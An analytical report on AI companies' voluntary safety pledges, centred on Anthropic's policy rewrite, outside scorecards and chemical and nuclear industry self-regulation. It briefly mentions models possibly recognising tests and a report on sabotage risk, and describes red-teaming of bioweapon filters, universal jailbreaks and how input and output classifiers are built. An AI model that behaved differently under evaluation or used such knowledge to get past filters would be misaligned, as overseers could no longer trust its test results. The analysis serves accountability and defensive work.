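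Anthropic's promises about rivals are in an appendix. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection and delay until it does. The appendix requires no delay in the most likely case, which falls between these two, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development.

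Anthropic's old policy included an AI research threshold. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to produce an "affirmative case" showing how it had reduced the risk from a model with goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgments than the company would like. Two weeks later, the company dropped the threshold. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had said it would, so the public got the analysis even though the rule requiring it was gone.

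Anthropic has revised the new threshold repeatedly. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest in early November, gives two ways of meeting it. Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for at most five times what those people cost. Or the pace of AI progress could double, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would improve about 81-fold (nine times nine). The baseline is the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research. Progress that merely held steady because AI tools kept it from slowing would therefore not count, however much work the tools were doing.

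Most of the other edits since February concern oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must disclose when it removes something from the public version. But it now has to show the complete report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

Risk Reports are the part of the rewrite most likely to raise p, the chance that somebody notices a problem. The policy requires Anthropic to explain why it is going ahead, including when it thinks the absolute risk is high and relies on the argument that rivals are no safer. In that case, the board and the Trust must both approve. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

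Outside review is compulsory if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The terms of the reviews so far have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or removed any part of it, but did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR much more access but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. That is much better than nothing, but readers now have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic.

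Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap tests whether goals can influence a company that is free to drop them. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the results. One goal was to find ways around Anthropic's biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the best human entries on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, nearly three months before the deadline.

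Anthropic also changed other goals. It postponed part of a project on extreme security from May to September to work on more ordinary security improvements first. In October it retired a goal about keeping Claude's behaviour in line with its published constitution, 18 days after the target date. By its own account, it had not tested its alignment arguments as extensively as intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic gave these reasons openly and they are sensible, but a company can nearly always find such reasons, and no outsider had to agree to them.

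### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic's official reason is a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately produce a result that none of them wants. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If only the careful ones stop, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

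This is the model's rising C, with the added claim that the public would bear part of it. The added claim matters more, because every company would rather not lose business, and that reason alone could excuse breaking almost any promise. If a lone pause makes a catastrophe more likely, keeping the promise would be wrong even if the company would lose little business. But nobody has tested whether a lone pause has that effect. The answer depends on how much safer Anthropic is than the companies that would overtake it, and whether a pause would shock governments into acting. GovAI thinks a pause could have been a credible signal of danger. Karnofsky thinks it would more likely have looked like a false alarm, because the evidence would not yet have been strong enough to convince people who weren't already worried.

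Karnofsky also gives a reason less related to rivals. As ASL-4 came closer, the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. People generally understood the higher levels to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be the same. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

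The people assessing the models knew what would follow if they declared a threshold crossed. The more burdensome the consequences, the more tempted assessors are to find that a model falls just short. This is a serious problem for any if-then commitment in which the same company decides whether the condition has been met. Stricter requirements make the promise look stronger, but they also make the company less likely to admit that it applies.

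One solution is to remove the consequence. Another would have been to let an outside party decide, which is closer to what Schelling had in mind. Anthropic wrote that outside bodies should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. GovAI suggested smaller steps that the company could have taken alone, such as setting a minimum budget or staff for the Roadmap's goals, or requiring board approval to release models above a certain capability. It also said that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation than it was.

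GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Even so, they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they pointed out that the company still sets its own goals and largely grades its own progress.

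### How firm was it?

The harshest criticism came from people who had taken the 2023 pledge seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken important promises that others relied on, and had made future agreements between companies and governments harder. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to, and didn't ask it to pause merely because it once said it would. But Mowshowitz held that a company still owes something to those who relied on its promise, even when it is right to break it.

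Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy's text always gave the company the right to revise it, and that both earlier versions contained an escape clause. Before joining Anthropic, Karnofsky had written about such clauses and included sample wording that would let a developer stop complying if a less careful rival came close to building better models. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky asked critics to specify who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of those promises.

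Critics can point to how Anthropic and its employees described the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees said that it bound the company in advance, like Ulysses tied to the mast. In 2023, when somebody complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the bolded sentence about pausing. Hubinger now says that he was describing where the lines were, not guaranteeing that Anthropic would never move them.

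That distinction is fair, but most of Habryka's complaint still stands. If the company can change the limit when it reaches it, then whether it stops depends on what its leaders think at the time, just as it would without a policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), published that May, still called the policy "a public commitment". Yet Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that staff could see early discussion of something like the version 3 approach as early as January 2025. Those discussions were not a decision, and the board approved the final version only shortly before its release. But for about a year, people outside the company were relying on a description that people inside were already thinking of replacing.

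Thomas thinks Anthropic's new policy is better and that the early versions were full of ambiguities. He also says that much of the first version, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be. He says this showed poor judgment, including his own. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

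The pledge was weaker on paper than most readers thought, but their mistake was reasonable. The exception in the second version applied if a rival had passed a threshold first or was about to. Readers would not have expected Anthropic to drop the pause before any rival had triggered it.

The company also gained some of the benefits of its commitments early. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance, accused Anthropic and its staff of using them to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment but disputed the point about regulation, saying the purpose had been to make such commitments easier to turn into law. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is even partly right, the simple model is too favorable to pledges, because it starts when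 a promise becomes hard to keep and ignores what the company has already gained by making it.

The quarrel about wording reflects a deeper disagreement about how people should react when a company revises a pledge. Karnofsky would like them to judge a new policy on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad. Mowshowitz replies that anger at broken commitments was the enforcement mechanism. Both have a point, but their positions conflict. If nobody minds revisions, a company loses almost nothing by rewriting its pledge, and the only companies that keep their pledges will be those that would have acted the same way without them. But companies that expect a strong backlash will stick to bad rules or, more likely, stop making specific promises. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected revisions to seem dishonourable.

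The evidence so far suggests that rewriting its pledge did Anthropic little commercial harm. The company lost standing with a small group of people who follow AI safety closely, but in the same months some ChatGPT users switched to Claude in protest at OpenAI's military work, and by the autumn Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### After the rewrite

GovAI worried that other developers would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in return. OpenAI dropped a promise soon afterwards, when its April 2026 principles omitted the Charter's offer to step aside. There is little reason to blame Anthropic for this, because the Charter clause dealt with a different situation and OpenAI had given itself room to relax its safeguards ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Google DeepMind had written even earlier, in its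 February 2025 framework, that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. By early 2026 Anthropic was, if anything, catching up with its rivals in making its promises conditional.

Anthropic's own models provided the more revealing test. In its August report, the company estimated that AI progress was less than twice as fast as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold of doubling the pace of progress. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at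 METR but took no part in the assessment, thought in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that they had.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated on November 10, in an amended prospectus for its share offering, that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

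Once the threshold is met, version 3.4 calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic tests of the models' alignment, and externally reviewed reports on all of this. The policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained and Anthropic's own protection falls short of theirs. A clear lead is hard to imagine with OpenAI and Google in the market, and one careless competitor is enough to cancel the duty to match the others. Under the old policy, dramatic acceleration was one of the thresholds that Karnofsky expected to require protection against state-backed hackers, which he thought would mean a pause or something equally drastic. The definitions differ, and the November finding rests on forecasts, so the old rule might not have applied yet, but whether it did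 would have been a pressing question. Anthropic removed the rule less than nine months before it declared the successor threshold met.

The same episode gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Anthropic declared the threshold met when, by its own account, none of its released models had reached it. A company facing a pause of several years would surely have waited for more proof. Another possible explanation is that the declaration appeared in a document for investors, who can sue over misleading statements, so F was much larger than for an ordinary policy page.

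On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The RSP required neither step. Anthropic had added a sentence in April saying it could pause whenever it saw fit, and it is equally free to resume. Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. A six-week training delay is probably too short to meet that condition, but the pause on releases has no fixed end.

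## How well companies have kept voluntary pledges

Anthropic is only one company, and it documents changes to its policy unusually well. Several groups have scored companies against a checklist to find out how the rest of the industry treats its promises. The scores range from fairly good to very poor, largely because the groups measured different things. Some looked at what companies disclose and others at the quality of their written plans, but very little of the evidence comes from observing what companies do.

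### The White House commitments, point by point

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 companies against the eight commitments of July 2023. The companies were the original seven signatories, eight more that signed that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. Because the commitments mix specific actions with general aims, the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage in the original text. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the passage described. News reports, leaks and outside analyses didn't count, nor did anything that appeared after 2024.

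Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving 480 scores each. They agreed on 363 of them, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest through discussion. That rate is modest for yes-or-no questions, since random answers would match half the time. The vague wording of the commitments caused much of the disagreement. For instance, it is hard to say what a company would have to do to break a promise of "advancing privacy".

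To protect model weights, for example, the companies had agreed to store and work with them in a suitably secure environment, set up a robust programme for detecting insider threats, and limit access to people whose jobs require it. The scorers made each commitment an indicator worth one point. OpenAI earned a point for the secure research environments it had described, and another for AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources such as weights. It earned nothing for insider threats. The scorers cited a news story headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", but under their rules a news story could not earn a point. OpenAI therefore scored two out of three, or 67%.

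Anthropic also got 67%, for a different pair of indicators. It had published its security practices, and its RSP mentioned an insider risk programme. It missed the third point because the policy described tools for managing access but didn't specify that they restricted access to the model weights.

Microsoft was the only other company to reach 67% by describing what it did. Google and Amazon got 33%, and everyone else got zero except Palantir, which sells data analysis software. Palantir passed by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it didn't develop frontier models, so Wang and colleagues give two averages for the commitment. The average is 22.9% if Palantir's pass is counted and 17% if Palantir is scored as zero. The paper's summary uses the second method, which puts 11 companies on zero. Model weight security has the lowest average of the eight commitments either way.

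The average company scored 52% over all 30 indicators in the published abstract by Wang and colleagues, and 53% in their longer version. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. This gap doesn't by itself show that the Forum makes its members behave better. The scorers gave members two of the 30 points for membership alone, accepting it as evidence that a company shares information about risks, and this accounts for about seven of the 33 percentage points between the groups. The members also include most of the companies that train the largest models and publish long reports about them, which they might have done without the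 Forum.

Companies seem to have kept the promises that took little effort or helped their business. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them. None had a programme that met the researchers' standard for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies passed because their main models produced neither. The eight whose models did averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

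These scores measure what companies disclose. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged a company to publish anything, so a company could protect its model weights very well, sensibly decline to describe how, and score zero. Scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

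They also scored each company's flagship model, whether or not the promise clearly covered it. The original seven companies' promises covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier. For the September group, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Some of the zeros may therefore be for models the company had made no promises about.

Several companies had published more flattering accounts of how they kept the commitments. Meta said it had shared information by releasing material on its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted this as public reporting instead, because sharing information with governments and rivals had to go beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not say that they covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better, with a web page that listed each of its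 commitments next to what it had done about it. A year after the original seven companies signed, MIT Technology Review asked them for an account, and all but Inflection replied. The magazine found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed the pledges, so even a perfect score would not show that they had changed anything as a result.

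### The promise to publish a safety framework

The central promise of the Seoul commitments is easier to check because it requires companies to publish a safety framework. METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that by December 2025, 20 companies had signed, four of them after the summit, and 12 had published a framework. Ten of the original 16 signatories had done so.

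METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published no such policy: Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and two later signatories from China, 01.AI and Minimax. IBM and Samsung had published less than they promised. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

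Compliance looked worse at the deadline, which *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, gives as February 10, 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to live up to every component of the promise. This is a strict test, since a company that missed one component fails it just as a company that ignored the whole promise does. But the companies had chosen the deadline and most of the content themselves.

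Counting published frameworks can overstate how well companies have kept their pledges. METR lists xAI among the 12 companies that published one, but xAI's framework became less specific between draft and final version. The draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. xAI had also committed to sharing its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

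### Grading the plans

The details about xAI come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all 12 documents on behalf of the nonprofit SaferAI. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover how a company finds risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises the people responsible. They scored each company on each criterion from 0%, for not mentioning the subject, to 100%.

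One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept. For cyberattacks this might be an amount of economic damage, and for biological weapons a number of deaths. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. This matters particularly for the Seoul commitments, whose signatories had agreed to say when a risk would become intolerable.

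Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, for the version of its RSP that preceded the 2026 rewrite. OpenAI got 33%, and G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, as the paper discloses. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

The scores are more informative when compared with what AI companies have already written than on their own, because the criteria describe an ideal taken from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of these provisions would score 54% overall, three times the median, and 75% on governance, against a median of 20%. Only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail, and seven of the 12 companies gave no role to internal auditors, although neither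 provision requires a scientific breakthrough.

A high score here means that a company has written down a fairly complete plan. The researchers took every plan at face value and checked whether it described a process, not whether the process was any good. For instance, a company that promised an outside audit could get credit for it even if it picked a pliable auditor, and a careful company could lose credit by describing its practices badly.

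Wording also affected the scores, with "we may consider" rated lower than "we will". This is partly why Meta (21%) finished just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), although other assessments that include research and published test results put Google DeepMind well ahead. Penalising vague language is reasonable if the aim is accountability. But it means that the company with the best score has the promises that are easiest to break, while a company with a very vague framework will score badly even though it has no broken promises on record.

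### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to judging companies' conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, publishes the index twice a year in the hope of embarrassing companies into improving. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, research papers, news reports and a survey of the companies.

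| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

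Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was only 0.02 short of a C+. A grade can also fall because the graders have become stricter. The gaps between the top three companies and the bottom three are much too large to explain this way.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the best overall grades, had all weakened or dropped the most demanding kind of promise, a pledge to pause on their own if they approached certain red lines. A company such as DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments or published a framework, had much less to retreat from. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already reported a persistent gap between the companies' published frameworks and their practices.

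The index is broader than the other two scorings but harder to interpret. It combines disclosure, planning and conduct in a single letter grade, and the evidence on conduct is uneven because the companies supply much of it. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026); Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Failing to answer doesn't prove bad practice, though a company with a good record would seem to have strong reason to respond.

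Apart from broken pledges, the graders criticized Anthropic's military work, including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. According to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about this, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He added that even such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. The index also mentions American allegations that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have military ties, which both companies deny. A company can keep its pledges and still do something that many people would consider unsafe or wrong, because it chooses what to pledge.

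Another approach is to test companies' products rather than rely on what they write. On December 1, 2026, a company that benchmarks AI models launched an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around the refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes it as a first step. A developer can't raise its score by publishing a better policy, but the index covers only one kind of safeguard. It could not detect a developer that protects its weights poorly or ignores its own rules about when to stop training.

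OpenAI came first in the White House scoring and second in the other two, yet California accuses it of failing to follow its own internal policies. The court has not yet decided whether the accusation is true. The scores are at most weak evidence against it, because none of the graders had access to OpenAI's internal records.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

To find out whether a pledge changes conduct, researchers need a measure of conduct that the companies don't control and a comparison group of similar companies that made no pledge. Nobody has both for AI, but Andrew King and Michael Lenox had them for the American chemical industry.

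In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish between one chemical company and another, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry codes typically originate in this kind of public distrust. Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that people consider untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

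In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, from preparing for emergencies to checking on suppliers, but set no targets for results. A company had to work on reducing its waste but could choose how much to cut, so in principle it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the study.

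*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care with the rest of the chemical industry. Since 1987, federal law had required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not their owners were members. The study covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

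A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity:

weighted emissions = the sum, over all chemicals, of pounds released ÷ pounds that trigger an emergency report

The trigger was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol (rubbing alcohol), so releasing a pound of arsenic counted the same as releasing 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. Next, they estimated what a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit in that year, and looked at the difference:

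relative emissions = weighted emissions − expected emissions

Suppose a plant emits 130 units when similar plants emit 100. The next year it emits 110, but similar plants are down to 80. The plant is cleaner, but it still emits 30 units more than its peers, so it has made no relative improvement. This matters because emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry during the study, so members and non-members alike could truthfully say that they were polluting much less.

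King and Lenox averaged the plants' results for each company and compared how fast members and non-members improved. They allowed for differences such as size, starting emissions and how well known the company was, which they measured by asking business students in New York which names they recognised. Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that controls for any fixed difference between companies. That method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. Overall, the study found no sign that Responsible Care made its members cleaner, and some evidence that they lagged behind.

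The proposed explanation has two parts. If an association can't keep bad performers out, they may join to hide among the good ones, which economists call adverse selection. If it can't check or punish members, they may adopt the outward form of the programme and skip the expensive part, which is called moral hazard. Membership then works like insurance, because after an accident a company can say it was following the industry's recognised code.

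Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, which is some evidence that companies joined to hide behind the programme. But most members in 1990 already belonged to the association when it made the programme compulsory, so they can't have joined for that reason. King and Lenox also found that the companies that joined later were no dirtier than the existing members. The other part of the explanation, that members faced too little pressure to change, fits the results better.

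The study has other limits. Its models explained only a small part of the variation in emissions, which often stay flat for years and then drop when a plant installs new equipment. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies. And the codes covered more than emissions. Responsible Care might have prevented accidents, which are too rare to show up well in this kind of data.

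The industry eventually accepted part of the criticism and introduced outside certification in the 2000s. The head of the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, told the trade publication 3E that 2023 had been its members' safest year yet. They recorded no deaths and 0.64 injuries for every 100 full-time employees, down from 0.74 the year before. As with the halving of emissions, it is impossible to tell what the programme contributed to these good results without a comparison with non-members.

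### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Like Responsible Care, it was an industry's own response to an accident that had alarmed the public. The institute, unlike the chemical association, inspected its members' plants, using teams that included experienced staff from other operators.

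The institute also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Twice it passed its assessment of a member to the Commission, which could then inspect that member, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. This was rare, but every operator knew it could happen. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 study King and Lenox discuss, called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

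Rees may well be right, but every American operator belonged to the institute, so there were no non-members to compare with. The Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from peer inspections and how much from the regulator. The nuclear companies had advantages that most industries lack. There were few of them, and regulation protected them from much of the competition that tempts companies to cut corners.

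From the two cases, King and Lenox hypothesized that self-regulation needs explicit penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Outsiders are needed because companies have their own interests when judging one another, and because antitrust law limits how far rivals can punish each other. These outsiders also need enough information to tell which companies deserve a penalty. King and Lenox thought that even the press or campaign groups might fill this role if they had good enough data.

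### Which of these conditions AI companies meet

Two industries aren't enough to prove a general rule, but they do suggest where to look:

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can measure the results | Yes, by inspecting plants | Yes, from emissions reports | Partly |
| Someone can impose a serious penalty | Yes | Not under the programme | Increasingly, but untested |
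| There are few companies to watch | Yes | No | Yes, at the frontier |
| Competition is weak | Yes | No | No |
| One company's failure hurts the rest | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The last condition gives companies a reason to make a promise, but it doesn't guarantee that they will fix the underlying problem. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting fish they need, whereas chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which an association can also improve through public relations. AI developers have some of both motives, since a catastrophe would harm them along with everyone else, but in an ordinary year they stand to lose their reputation. When four nonprofits sued five developers at once in November 2026, they treated the industry as a group, much as the public once treated chemical companies.

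AI developers differ most from the nuclear industry in how fiercely they compete. A utility could shut a reactor for repairs without fearing that a rival would permanently take its customers, but AI developers do have that fear. Having few companies at the frontier makes monitoring easier but may intensify competition, since each company can see exactly who would overtake it.

Measurement is the most neglected condition. AI has no equivalent of the toxic emissions register, which counted the emissions people were worried about and covered companies whether or not they had made promises. The scorecards rely mainly on documents that developers choose to publish. METR's reviews of Anthropic go much deeper but cover only that company. It is also unclear what a register for AI should count. It could count break-ins by models and successful attacks on safeguards. Catastrophes are too rare to use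 as a measure, as accidents were in the chemical study.

Penalties have changed the most. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and rated the voluntary commitments of frontier developers the weakest in design. Rost defines accountability as requiring that outsiders can see what a company does, demand an explanation from it, and impose consequences. Scorecards help outsiders see what companies do and occasionally prompt an explanation. Rost was the only rater, and acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effects of weak institutions from the difficulty of overseeing very capable systems. But the US Food and Drug Administration can recall a medical device that uses AI, a power the Future of Life Institute lacks.

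California can now fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, and the White House is moving in a similar direction. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. They also say the Trump administration's current approach effectively requires approval before a company releases an advanced model, although Congress has not yet passed a law requiring it.

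If this lasts, American developers will face something like a standing threat of government intervention. The auditors could become King and Lenox's informed outsiders if they see internal records and can take what they find to someone with the power to act. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, can replace it, and is the only one it reports to, the public would be in about the same position as under Responsible Care, relying on an assurance that the company had checked.

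## How safety promises direct research

Safety promises also influence what researchers work on. If a company promises to have a safeguard ready by the time its models reach a dangerous level of ability, someone has to invent a test for that ability and a safeguard that works. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, which still protect its products, grew out of a promise of this kind. A company may also promise a scientific result by a certain date, as OpenAI did when it founded its Superalignment team, which lasted ten months.

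### From a threshold to a filter

Before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's RSP set a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model would cross it if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make, obtain or use such weapons. Anthropic then had to meet its ASL-3 standard, which meant making the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question" and protecting its weights from most thieves.

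"Robust" is not something an engineer can start building on Monday morning, so Anthropic broke this part of the standard down into criteria. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) matches each one with the company's response:

| Criterion | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Work out how attackers might use the model | Consulted experts on biological weapons |
| Have several layers of defence | Added live filters, later checks of conversations, rewards for reporting flaws, and monitoring of forums and black markets |
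| Red-team the defences | Attacked them during research, before release and through the reward programme |
| Repair weaknesses quickly | Developed ways to retrain the filters within days or weeks |
| Monitor use | Relied on the later checks, the rewards and the forum monitoring |
| Make room for trusted users | Gave vetted organisations exemptions |
| Cover other companies' platforms | Ran the same live filters there |

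In van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, this is the step where a broad promise becomes a list of specifications.

The live filters needed the most new research. Models already refuse many dangerous requests, but users can sometimes get around this with a jailbreak, a request worded so that the model answers anyway. A universal jailbreak works on nearly any dangerous question. Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because its experts thought that making a weapon takes a long time and often goes wrong, so an attacker would need help repeatedly. It did not design the filters to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

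Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the filters work:

1. Staff write a list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. It permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.
2. Claude writes a large number of sample requests and answers of both kinds, then translates them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Engineers use these samples to train two classifiers, which are models that sort text into harmless and harmful.
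4. The input classifier checks the user's request and the output classifier checks Claude's answer. Either can block the exchange.

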